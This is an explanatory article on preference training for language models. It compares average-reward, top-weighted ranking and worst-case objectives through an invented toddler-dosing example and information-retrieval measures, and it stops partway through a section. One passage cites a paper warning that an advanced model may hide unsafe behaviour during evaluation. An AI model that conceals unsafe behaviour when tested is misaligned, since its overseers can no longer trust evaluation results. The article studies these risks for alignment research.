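# Should alignment objectives care more about the worst response than the best?

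## What would it mean for training to care more about the worst response?

During preference training, developers adjust a language model to fit judgements, made by people or other AI models, about which responses to a prompt are better. They usually aim for a high average score, and several newer methods borrow from web search the idea that mistakes at the top of a list matter most. Neither approach gives extra weight to the rare response that could injure someone. Some researchers think the training objective, the quantity that training tries to increase, should give that response extra weight. Others would rather focus on the responses that users normally see.

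### From comparisons to a trained model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce many different responses, and each complete response y has some probability, written π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Each response a user gets is one draw from the policy. Millions of users get millions of draws, and some of those will be responses that no tester ever saw.

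The classic method for training a policy on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of its responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned to score responses from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to score higher. Labelers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

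RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparing answers remains useful where no answer key exists. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that safety and tone are hard to specify through a single correct response, and that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

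To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The more A's reward r exceeds B's, the more likely a judge is to prefer A. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable.

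The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so no particular score marks a response as dangerous. The label "chosen" is also relative. Lambert notes that it means better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong.

The policy then trains on the RLHF objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

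This objective maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before preference training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and π_ref, multiplied by β. It is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and an unconstrained policy will find odd responses that score well without being good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

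The objective has an exact solution, which does not depend on the training algorithm:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. With β at 0.5, if one response scores one point lower than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 7.4. No finite reward reduces a probability to zero, so any response the reference policy could produce remains possible, however bad it is.

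Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution around. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off the policy, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison:

implicit reward of y = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. With β at 0.1, a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value has an implicit reward of about −0.23. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its updates are larger when the policy currently ranks a pair in the wrong order. But the loss has no term for how much better the preferred response is, and Lambert observes that DPO in its basic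 form gives every pair equal weight.

### Eight answers to one parent

In an invented example, a parent asks a model how much liquid painkiller to give a feverish toddler. The model writes eight responses, and a judge gives each a quality label between 0 and 1.

| Position | Quality label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Correct dose for the child's weight, with the interval, the daily limit and a reminder to check the bottle's strength |
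| 2 | 0.85 | The same information, less clearly laid out |
| 3 | 0.70 | Correct, but buried in a long essay on fever |
| 4 | 0.60 | Directions to the dosing chart on the package, without figures |
| 5 | 0.45 | General advice on fever and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist |
| 6 | 0.30 | A bare refusal to discuss medicines |
| 7 | 0.15 | A useless reply that never reaches the question |
| 8 | 0.05 | A fluent, confident answer with ten times the correct dose |

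The eighth error happens to real families. *Be Careful, Mom and Doc* (Hon and Leung, 2009) describes a five-month-old whose mother gave him 15 mL of paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead of 1.5 mL because she had left out the decimal point on the bottle's label. After three such doses he was vomiting and had abnormal liver tests, but he recovered with an antidote. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, a review of paediatric prescribing, likewise attributes errors of tenfold or more to miscalculation or a misplaced decimal point.

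A language model would probably recommend an overdose only rarely. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby et al., 2025) tested 101 nurses and three models on nine dosing problems in mid-2024. The nurses averaged 93%. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic made no mistakes, while a small model from Meta got about a third wrong, always by giving too little. Models have improved a great deal since. But nine problems are too few to reveal the kind of mistake at issue here, which might occur once in ten thousand answers.

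The first response scores 0.10 higher than the second, and the seventh scores 0.10 higher than the eighth. The first gap reflects a small difference in clarity, while the second separates a useless reply from an overdose that would poison a child. The labels record quality, and they reflect severity, meaning how much harm a response would do, only to the extent that the judge took it into account. A scale that stops at zero leaves little room for that. The comparisons are no better, since only one of the 28 pairs formed by eight ranked responses compares the useless reply with the overdose.

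On this prompt, a steady policy that always gives the second response has an average label of 0.85. A brilliant policy that gives the first response 999 times in a thousand and the overdose once has an average of 0.949. The brilliant policy also has a 99.9% win rate against the steady one, since its response is worse only when it gives the overdose. With these labels, the overdose would have to come up one time in nine for the two averages to be equal. But a judge could have scored the overdose at −1,000 instead of 0.05, and then the steady policy would have the higher average. So the example alone does not show whether the problem is taking averages or the scores being averaged.

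### What "worst" refers to

People who want training to attend to the worst case may mean at least three different things, and a method can improve one without affecting the others.

The worst response may mean the lowest-ranked one in a training list. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) samples eight responses per prompt, labels each between 0 and 1, and trains the policy to rank them, using the policy's implicit rewards as the ranking scores. An objective focused on the bottom of the list would put heavy weight on ranking the seventh and eighth responses correctly. But eight responses from a competent model will usually contain no dangerous advice, such as recommending an overdose, and the lowest-ranked may just be dull. Lists can also include responses from other sources, which the model in training might almost never write.

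A second meaning of "the worst response" is the lower tail of what the policy itself produces. If we draw 10,000 responses to the parent's question from the trained policy and sort them by score, the worst 1% are the bottom hundred, whatever they contain. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this meaning in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They object that limits on average harm let very safe responses offset harmful ones, so they train instead on conditional value at risk, the average score over the worst fraction of outcomes. Medical advice is one of their examples of a setting where even a small chance of severe harm may be unacceptable.

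Finally, "worst" can refer to the prompt. A policy might answer the toddler question safely in all 10,000 draws and still fail when a parent misreads a smudged label, types "15 mL" and asks for confirmation. It might also fail when someone tries to extract a dangerous answer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses this sense of "worst" when it calls for bounds on worst-case outcomes under partly adversarial conditions. It also warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) is relevant to both the lower tail and the worst prompt. It presents a way to estimate the probability of a harmful output for a given query, and its estimates can show how sensitive a model is to changes in the wording.

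Caring about the worst response is different from caring about the worst-off group of annotators. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that averaging hides disagreement, because a response that half the population loves and half detests can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. That problem concerns whose preferences should count, and by how much, whereas the overdose would be a disaster by anyone's standards.

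### The top of the list or the bottom?

One reason to care more about the best responses is that the parent receives a single response, not a ranked list of eight. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the good responses gain, the others lose. If training moves nearly all of the probability onto the first two responses, the order of the last two hardly matters. A top-weighted objective counts errors near the top of a list more heavily, so on this view it focuses training where users will notice it.

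Several groups have built such objectives from discounted gain, a search-engine measure that gives an item less credit the lower it ranks. In the *LiPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that their version beat DPO and kept improving as the lists grew longer. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) and *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) also report gains over earlier methods. These results are decent evidence about ordinary quality but weaker evidence about danger, since the main *LiPO* tests used summaries and dialogues selected for helpfulness, where a bad answer is usually harmless.

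Focusing on the worst responses can also make a model less helpful. The refusal ranked sixth won't get anyone poisoned, but it doesn't help a parent who needs an answer at two in the morning. Even Liu and colleagues, who train for risk aversion, accept that too much caution can make responses less helpful and less varied in casual conversation or creative writing.

The case for giving more weight to the worst response rests on scale and severity. *Estimating Tail Risks* notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million probability happens about a thousand times daily. If some of those failures are irreversible, slightly better wording for everyone else does not make up for them. *Epistemic Norms* argues that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not capture what matters. Its model is nuclear regulation, where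 regulators require layers of independent protection and do not settle for a good expected outcome.

Ouyang and colleagues applied both priorities in the InstructGPT project. They told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. Labelers also flagged individual faults, such as harmful advice, but most of these were too rare to show a significant difference between models. People who care more about the best responses can take that rarity as a sign that severe failures were not the pressing problem, though those more concerned with the worst can reply that a few hundred harmless answers are weak evidence that the next million will be harmless too.

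The two sides can accept each other's arithmetic. They disagree largely about whether raising the good responses removes the overdose along with everything else near the bottom, or leaves it at a low rate that still makes it a regular event under heavy use. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives some support to the second possibility. If the reward model scores the useless reply and the overdose about equally, training makes both rarer but leaves the odds between them about where the reference policy had them.

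## Why do search engines reward getting the top of the list right?

Most search engine users look at the first few results and never see the rest. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, therefore judge a ranking mostly by its top results. They built this priority into the measures they use to compare search engines, and then into the losses used to train them. But average scores hide some search failures, and researchers have devised measures for those too.

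### Discounted cumulative gain

Around 2000, most tests of search engines classed documents as either relevant or irrelevant. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual comparison of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, a document counted as relevant if it had one sentence on the topic. A system that found excellent documents could score no better than one that found marginal ones. In 2002, Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed grading documents on a scale, adding up the grades from the top of the list down, and reducing each grade more the lower the document ranked. They argued that a document further down is worth less because users are less likely to look at it, since they run out of time and patience and may already have learned what they needed.

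Their version divided each label by the logarithm of its rank. Later work mostly uses a variant that appears in Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*:

DCG = Σ (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + rank)

The top of the fraction is the gain and the bottom is the discount. With labels from 0 to 4, the gains are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, so an excellent document is worth far more than a good one. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides the total by the highest DCG any ordering could achieve for that query, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

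Suppose a parent searches for a toddler's painkiller dose and gets five pages in the ideal order.

| Rank | Label | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 1.00 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1.58 | 4.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.00 |

The DCG is 21.35. Swapping the top two pages lowers it to 18.39, for an NDCG of 0.862. Swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 21.30, for an NDCG of 0.998. The mistake at the top lowers the DCG 67 times as much because the gap between the gains there is 8 times as large and the discount changes 8.4 times as fast.

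Now suppose a forum post recommending ten times the correct dose replaces the off-topic fifth page. Its label is also 0, so the DCG is the same. A bad document lowers the score only by taking a place that a better one could have had. Negative labels would barely help, because 2^label − 1 never falls below −1. An evaluator could enter a gain of −1,000 directly, but the discount would still shrink it at lower ranks.

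Järvelin and Kekäläinen called the choice of gains "inherently quite arbitrary" and recommended trying several. When they did this with five systems from the 1998 conference, the two weakest swapped places on average NDCG if a highly relevant document was worth a hundred marginal ones instead of one. They considered it a strength of an older measure, satisfaction–frustration–total, that it could penalize a system for returning irrelevant documents. In their own measures, irrelevant documents add nothing to the score.

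The discount roughly models how a person reads a list of results. Järvelin and Kekäläinen decided against dividing by the rank itself because then only the first few documents would matter. They divided by its logarithm instead, using base 2 to model an impatient searcher and base 10 to model a persistent one. Burges and colleagues counted only the top 15 results, slightly more than most users look at initially.

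Other measures model the reader more explicitly. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes expected reciprocal rank, in which a user reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page:

ERR = Σ (1/rank) · R · (chance that no earlier page satisfied the user), where R = (2^label − 1) / 2^(highest label)

In the example, the first page satisfies 94% of users, and fewer than 3% reach the fourth. A swap at the top now carries about 2,800 times the penalty of a swap at the bottom.

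### From counting wrong pairs to weighting them

NDCG is hard to train on directly because it depends on a model's scores only through the order they produce. A small change in a score usually leaves NDCG unchanged, but when two documents trade places, NDCG jumps. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) points out that its derivatives are therefore either zero or undefined, so they can't guide gradient descent, which improves a model by following derivatives.

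RankNet, the Microsoft method that Burges and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoids the problem by training on pairs. For every pair in which document i has a higher label than document j, the cost is

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s is the model's score. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, the same loss that developers use to fit reward models. On 2,834 test queries from a commercial search engine, a two-layer network trained this way reached an average NDCG of 0.488, against 0.460 for the best of the earlier methods.

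RankNet's loss doesn't depend on where in the list a wrongly ordered pair sits. Burges gives the example of a list with one relevant page at the top and another far down, which has thirteen wrongly ordered pairs. Moving the top page down three places and the lower one up five reduces the errors to eleven, but the user now meets three irrelevant pages before a relevant one. Burges explains in Microsoft Research's *RankNet*, a retrospective published a decade later, that the method concentrated on ordering documents deep in the list and did too little to improve the few links that users saw.

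The remedy was LambdaRank. Training needs only the gradients, the small pushes up or down that each pair gives to its two documents. So Burges and colleagues kept RankNet's pushes and multiplied each one by the amount that swapping the pair would change NDCG:

|ΔNDCG| = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

G is a document's gain divided by the best possible DCG, and D is the discount at its current rank. In the five-page example, the weight is 0.138 for the top two pages, 0.002 for the bottom two, and 0.431 for the best and worst pages, the largest of any pair. LambdaRank therefore pushes hard against a worthless page at the top and gives little weight to the order of pages near the bottom.

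Multiplying gradients by a convenient number doesn't guarantee that training will maximise NDCG. Burges describes an empirical check in which researchers nudge a trained model's weights in random directions. If they try 459 directions and NDCG falls in every one, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. LambdaRank did well in such tests, but for years nobody could write down the loss it was minimising.

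Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, supplied one. Their procedure sorts the documents by current score, holds the resulting pair weights fixed while it improves the scores, and then sorts again. LambdaRank is a special case, and they proved that its loss is a rather loose upper bound on the amount by which NDCG falls short. They also derived a tighter bound, in which the positional part of the weight depends only on how many places separate the two documents:

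|1/D_d − 1/D_(d+1)|, where d is the difference between the two ranks

Two adjacent items at the bottom then get the same positional weight as two at the top. In the example, the top pair counts eight times as much as the bottom pair instead of 67 times, and the remaining difference comes entirely from the gains. So two losses designed to optimize NDCG can still weight the bottom of a list quite differently.

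The tighter bound did not always produce a better ranker. On a large Microsoft dataset, with well-tuned decision trees, it scored 50.1% on NDCG for the top five results, while LambdaMART (the decision-tree version of LambdaRank) scored 50.7% and a mixture of the two losses scored 51.2%. With LambdaMART's settings, the tighter bound scored 98.7% on the training data, a clear sign of overfitting.

When Wang and colleagues cared only about the top k results, they dropped every pair in which both documents ranked below k, so the order of those documents had no direct effect on training. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Top-𝐾 Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*, called this shortcut unsound and replaced it with losses with a firmer theoretical basis. The older approach is still in everyday use, and the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a popular machine learning library,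 is based on LambdaMART.

ListMLE, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, treats the list as a whole. If documents 1 to n are in the correct order, the model gives that order the probability

P = Π e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_(i+1)) + … + e^(s_n))

This is the Plackett-Luce model. It describes someone who picks the best document from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With only two documents, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The loss, −log P, contains neither labels nor a discount.

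ListMLE is a ranking loss, but unlike DCG it doesn't give extra weight to the top of the list. If the five pages have scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping the scores of the top two raises the loss by 0.75, and swapping those of the bottom two raises it by 1.00, though these figures depend on the scores. This fits the goal of Xia and colleagues, which was to get the entire order right. They counted a list with any error as wrong and left penalties that vary with position for future work.

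### The worst queries

Averages worried search researchers long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. From 2003, Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran the Robust track, a TREC competition about the queries on which systems do badly. Voorhees (2005), in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, reported on a new measure, geometric mean average precision:

GMAP = (AP₁ × AP₂ × … × APₙ)^(1/n)

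Average precision (AP) scores the results for one query between 0 and 1, and is higher when the relevant documents come early. MAP, the usual summary, is the ordinary average of these scores across queries. GMAP is their geometric mean, so it depends on the ratio by which each query's score improves. Raising one query from 0.01 to 0.02 helps as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. A single zero would make GMAP zero, so evaluators replace zeros with a tiny positive number.

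Voorhees introduced the track by observing that "users remember abject failures" and that a few of them can make people give up on a system, even though they barely change its average score. Tests on 250 queries suggested that GMAP gave these failures suitable weight and was more stable than other measures that focus on queries with poor results. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* describes that year's set of 50 queries, which were chosen because they had been difficult on another collection.

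Choosing an arithmetic or geometric mean can reverse a comparison between systems. In NIST's *Robust track results*, an RMIT University run that searched with each topic's full description had a MAP of 0.160 and a GMAP of 0.066. Another RMIT run, which used only the short titles, had a slightly lower MAP of 0.157 but a higher GMAP of 0.089. The descriptions helped a little on average but evidently did badly on some queries.

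"Worst" here means the worst query, which corresponds to the worst prompt for a language model. The lowest possible score for a query means that the system found nothing relevant, and GMAP has no way to record that a result was dangerous.

### Worse than before

A company replacing its search engine has a narrower worry, that queries which used to work will stop working. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012), in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, noted that new ranking models often hurt many queries even when they improve the average, and trained models for effectiveness and robustness together. Their measure of risk became known as URisk when TREC adopted it in 2013 and 2014, according to *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*:

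URisk = (1/n) · [total gains − (1 + α) · total losses]

A gain is the amount by which the new system beats a baseline on a query, and a loss is the amount by which it falls short. URisk is the ordinary average difference when α is 0, but when α is 5 each loss counts six times as much as a gain of the same size.

NIST's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results* include a University of Delaware run that beat a baseline built with Terrier, an open-source search engine, by 0.065 on average NDCG. With α, the extra weight on losses, set to 5, the run scored −0.154. These two figures imply average gains of 0.109 per query and average losses of 0.044, so the run no longer counts as an improvement once α passes about 1.5. No experiment can determine what α should be, because it expresses how much more the evaluator minds a query getting worse than one getting better.

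URisk addresses the worst changes rather than the worst results, so if the old and new systems both send the parent to the tenfold dose, the query adds nothing to the losses. The score also depends on the baseline. Against a different one, the Delaware run scored −0.113 with α at 5. *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) explains that the 2014 competition asked participants to control their systems' risk against several baselines.

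### Harmful documents

The TREC Health Misinformation track comes closest to separating a dangerous answer from a useless one. Its 2021 queries asked whether a treatment works, such as putting ice on a burn. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* treats a document with incorrect information as harmful, not merely irrelevant. Assessors judged each document's usefulness, its credibility and whether it supported the treatment. The organisers combined these judgements into a scale from 12, for very useful, correct and highly credible documents, down to −3. Useless documents get 0, and incorrect ones get −1 to −3, with the most credible scored lowest.

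The organisers considered feeding these values into NDCG and decided against it. They argued that NDCG would ignore the incorrect information, and that their scale records only which documents they prefer, not how much gain each one brings. They made two ideal orderings instead, one of the helpful documents and one of the harmful documents with the most harmful first. They then measured how closely each system's list matched each ordering. The measure, called compatibility, is up to scaling

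(1 − p) · Σ p^(i−1) · (documents shared by the top i of both lists) / i

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the reader's patience. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful ordering and low compatibility with the harmful one.

| System | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword method | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| BM25 results reordered by a language model for relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
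| Combined models of usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |

The keyword system matched the harmful ordering better than the helpful one. Reordering its results for relevance increased both scores, since a page of confident misinformation about ice on burns is highly relevant to the question. The other system in the table found less material that was helpful and much less that was harmful, but the two systems have almost the same difference between helpful and harmful scores. Comparing systems only by that difference treats a gain in help as canceling out an equal gain in harm.

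The best systems scored about 0.298 for help and 0.040 for harm, but people had first rewritten the questions to match the known answers. This suggests ranking by correctness can work well when the system knows what is correct, which is the hard part. The evidence is fairly limited, because assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 topics and the analysis left out three of those because they lacked harmful documents.

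Ordinary NDCG can fail to penalize incorrect documents near the top of the list. In NIST's *Results* for the same track, one run had an NDCG of 0.386 for usefulness, a score that ignores whether documents are correct. Its first ten results contained an average of 1.8 incorrect documents and 1.4 that were both useful and correct.

Even compatibility gives a harmful document less weight when it sits further down the list. This is reasonable for search because an irrelevant result at rank 20 hardly affects the user, and a dangerous one there will mislead few people. The assumption that lower-ranked results matter less may fail for a language model, which gives the parent one response instead of a list. How often the eighth-best response appears depends on the policy, not just on its rank, and when it does appear, the parent sees no better answers above it.

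## What do ranking losses teach a language model about its worst responses?

Researchers have adopted ranking losses from search for preference training almost unchanged. On the eight answers to the parent, the best known of these losses pushes hard against the answer recommending an overdose when the policy favours it. Once the policy ranks that answer last, the loss does almost nothing to keep it below the useless reply. The published experiments don't show how much this matters, because nearly all of them counted wins rather than harms.

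### Responses as documents

In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as a search query and the responses as documents. A search engine scores documents with a ranking model, whereas *LiPO* uses each response's implicit reward from DPO as its score, s_i.

Any ranking loss can now train a language model. RankNet's pairwise loss on a list of two responses is exactly DPO. A hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)), gives a version of SLiC, another preference-training method, in which a pair adds no loss once the better response scores at least one point higher. For longer lists, ListMLE gives a form of DPO that uses full rankings.

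Implicit rewards measure how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not how often the policy produces it. A response that recommends an overdose can therefore rank last while the policy still sometimes generates it.

Liu and colleagues objected that nearly all existing methods use only the order of the labels. Those methods treat a list labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) the same as one labelled (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), although the first has an excellent response and a terrible one and the second has three of about the same quality. Their method, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's loss by its LambdaRank weight, Δ_ij, which combines the pair's differences in gain and discount. It ranks the responses by their current implicit rewards and does not divide the weights by the best possible DCG. If both lists are in the right order, each pair in the widely spread list gets 42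 to 58 times the weight of the matching pair in the other.

So LiPO-λ could respond to severity if the labels reflected it, but in the main experiments they mostly didn't. A second model estimated the chance that each response would beat each of the others, and a response's label was the average of those chances. Suppose this model gives every comparison a probability of 0 or 1, and a response's comparison with itself counts as a half. Then the worst of eight responses gets 0.5/8, or 0.0625, and the next worst gets 0.1875. Every neighbouring pair is 0.125 apart, whether the worst response is dull or could kill someone.

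### Where the overdose sits in the list

The original labels for the eight answers run from 0.95 for the clear, correct dose down to 0.15 for the useless reply and 0.05 for the overdose. If the policy already ranks the answers correctly, the weight is 0.0477 on the top pair and 0.0013 on the bottom pair, so the top pair counts 36 times as much. The difference in gains contributes a factor of only 1.7 to that ratio, and the difference in positions contributes a factor of 21.

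Now suppose the policy ranks the overdose first and moves every other response down one place. The table gives the weight on each pair that includes the overdose.

| Label of the other response | Weight with the overdose last | Weight with the overdose first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.614 | 0.331 |
| 0.85 | 0.242 | 0.384 |
| 0.70 | 0.109 | 0.335 |
| 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.295 |
| 0.45 | 0.024 | 0.213 |
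| 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.131 |
| 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| Total | 1.053 | 1.739 |

The pair of the overdose and the useless reply now counts 38 times as much as before. The pair with the best response counts less, because the two are now neighbours. The total rises by about two thirds, which understates the change, since the weight is only part of the push. Each pair pushes its worse response down by

Δ_ij · σ(−(s_i − s_j))

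and the σ term is close to zero when the better response is far ahead and close to one when it is far behind. If neighbouring responses are half a point apart in implicit reward, the total push on the overdose is 1.39 when it ranks first and 0.051 when it ranks last. A policy that favours the overdose gets a correction 27 times as strong.

With the overdose last, the push on the useless reply is 0.063, slightly more than the 0.051 on the overdose, because the useless reply's score is closer to those of the good responses. If the scores could move independently, the next training step would bring the two closer together. The overdose gets the larger push only if neighbouring scores are less than about a quarter of a point apart. The comparison with the useless reply contributes about 1% of the total push on the overdose.

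### Other losses on the same list

Other ranking losses do more to separate the bottom two responses. The next table uses the same correctly ordered list, with neighbours again half a point apart. The losses have different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Loss | Downward push on the useless reply | Downward push on the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| LiPO-λ | 0.063 | 0.051 |
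| Pairwise, equal weights | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| ListMLE | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Softmax | −0.017 | 0.000 |

When all pairs have equal weight, the comparison between the two worst responses counts as much as any other. The overdose response loses all seven of its comparisons, while the useless reply beats the overdose response, and that win keeps its score higher.

ListMLE goes further, because it builds the ranking one choice at a time. Its last term that depends on the scores contains only the two worst responses:

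−log(e^(s_7) / (e^(s_7) + e^(s_8)))

This is the DPO loss for ranking the useless reply above the overdose, at full weight. Its strength depends on the gap between the two scores and not on the labels, so ListMLE would push apart two harmless replies at the bottom of another list just as strongly if their score gap were the same.

The softmax loss compares target shares, which are the labels divided by their sum, with actual shares, which are computed from the implicit rewards as e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j). The target is 3.7% for the useless reply and 1.2% for the overdose. At half-point gaps the overdose is already at 1.2%, so the push on it is practically zero. If its share fell further, the loss would push it back up. A label of exactly zero would remove that floor, but a judge might give the overdose a small positive label for fluent writing, which trains the policy to keep a small share for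 it.

### What the LiPO experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on T5-large, an earlier-generation model with 770 million parameters. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations from the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue data. For each prompt, they drew eight responses from the model before preference training, and a T5 model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair. Its choices matched human judgements 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue, so many of its comparisons were wrong.

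The responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words, and only the 40 most likely tokens were allowed at each step. These settings are sensible for producing good text, but they also keep unusual responses out of the training lists, including some of the rare bad ones.

The table shows how often the trained policies beat the reference answers in the datasets. The proxy judge is the T5 model that labelled the training lists. The other judge is PaLM 2, a Google language model that had no part in training.

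| Loss | Summaries, proxy | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiPO-λ | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| ListMLE | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| Softmax | 75.40% | 58.60% | 73.21% | 28.87% |

LiPO-λ came first on every measure, though its lead on summaries under PaLM 2 was within the margin of error. Human raters also preferred it, picking its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for ListMLE. On dialogue they picked LiPO-λ 27% of the time and the other two 20% each. Its advantage on summaries shrank when the policy was the 11-billion-parameter T5, where raters chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and DPO 25%.

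Liu and colleagues also tested the weights. They tried fixing the difference in gains at one, fixing the difference in discounts at one, and making all the weights equal. The full formula did best on both datasets. Removing the rank discount, which favours the top of the list, made the results worse.

None of these results measure how bad a model's worst responses are. The raters gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 5, and the published averages differ by less than 0.2 points. PaLM 2's instructions for dialogue were to choose the more helpful response. A policy that wrote something dangerous once in a thousand answers would have scored practically the same as one that never did.

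### Is the emphasis on the top what helps?

If putting more weight on the top-ranked responses is what improves a model's responses, then putting more weight on the worst means giving up some quality. The later experiments only weakly support this.

Zhao and colleagues trained on a smooth approximation of NDCG, and their baselines included LambdaRank weights and equal weights. They used lists of eight responses and measured each trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions judged by GPT-4, Mistral-7B had a win rate of 86.1% with LambdaRank weights and 82.8% with equal weights. But equal weights were slightly ahead when either of two reward models was the judge. The results split the same way with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B.

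Their other tests also make it hard to attribute the gains to the discount. Performance tended to fall when they brought their approximation closer to the true NDCG. Replacing the gain 2^label − 1 with the plain label made little difference. Counting only the top four places in a list of eight, which removes any reward for ordering the bottom four among themselves, lowered one win rate from 64.3% to 61.9%. So the policy seems to have learned something useful from the order of the weaker responses, even for ordinary quality.

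When Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only on the best response against the worst, it won 74.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Training on the best against each of the others raised that to 86.7%. They attribute the difference to some bad responses being so obviously bad that the model learns little from rejecting them. They measured quality and did not check which policy wrote fewer harmful answers.

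*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* argues most explicitly for prioritising the top of the ranking. Its method, DRPO, sorts the responses with a network of comparisons between neighbours. In an ordinary sort, each comparison either swaps two items or leaves them in place. DRPO blends the two outcomes, which makes the result smooth enough for gradient descent. It then gives each position in the sorted list a weighted average of the labels of the responses that might belong there, and computes NDCG from these averages.

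DRPO also replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, and adds a margin by which the better response must outscore the worse one. The margin starts from a fixed amount for each rank separating the two responses, so this part of the method doesn't favour the top of the ranking.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, DRPO had a 69.1% win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 63.0% for LiPO-λ, with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model, replacing the NDCG loss with one that treats all positions equally cut the win rate from 42.8% to 33.1%. The replacement also discarded the label values, so the drop may not be due only to the loss of top-weighting.

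A test of four discounts is cleaner because it varies only the emphasis on position. The middle column gives the top pair's positional weight divided by the bottom pair's, for a list of eight.

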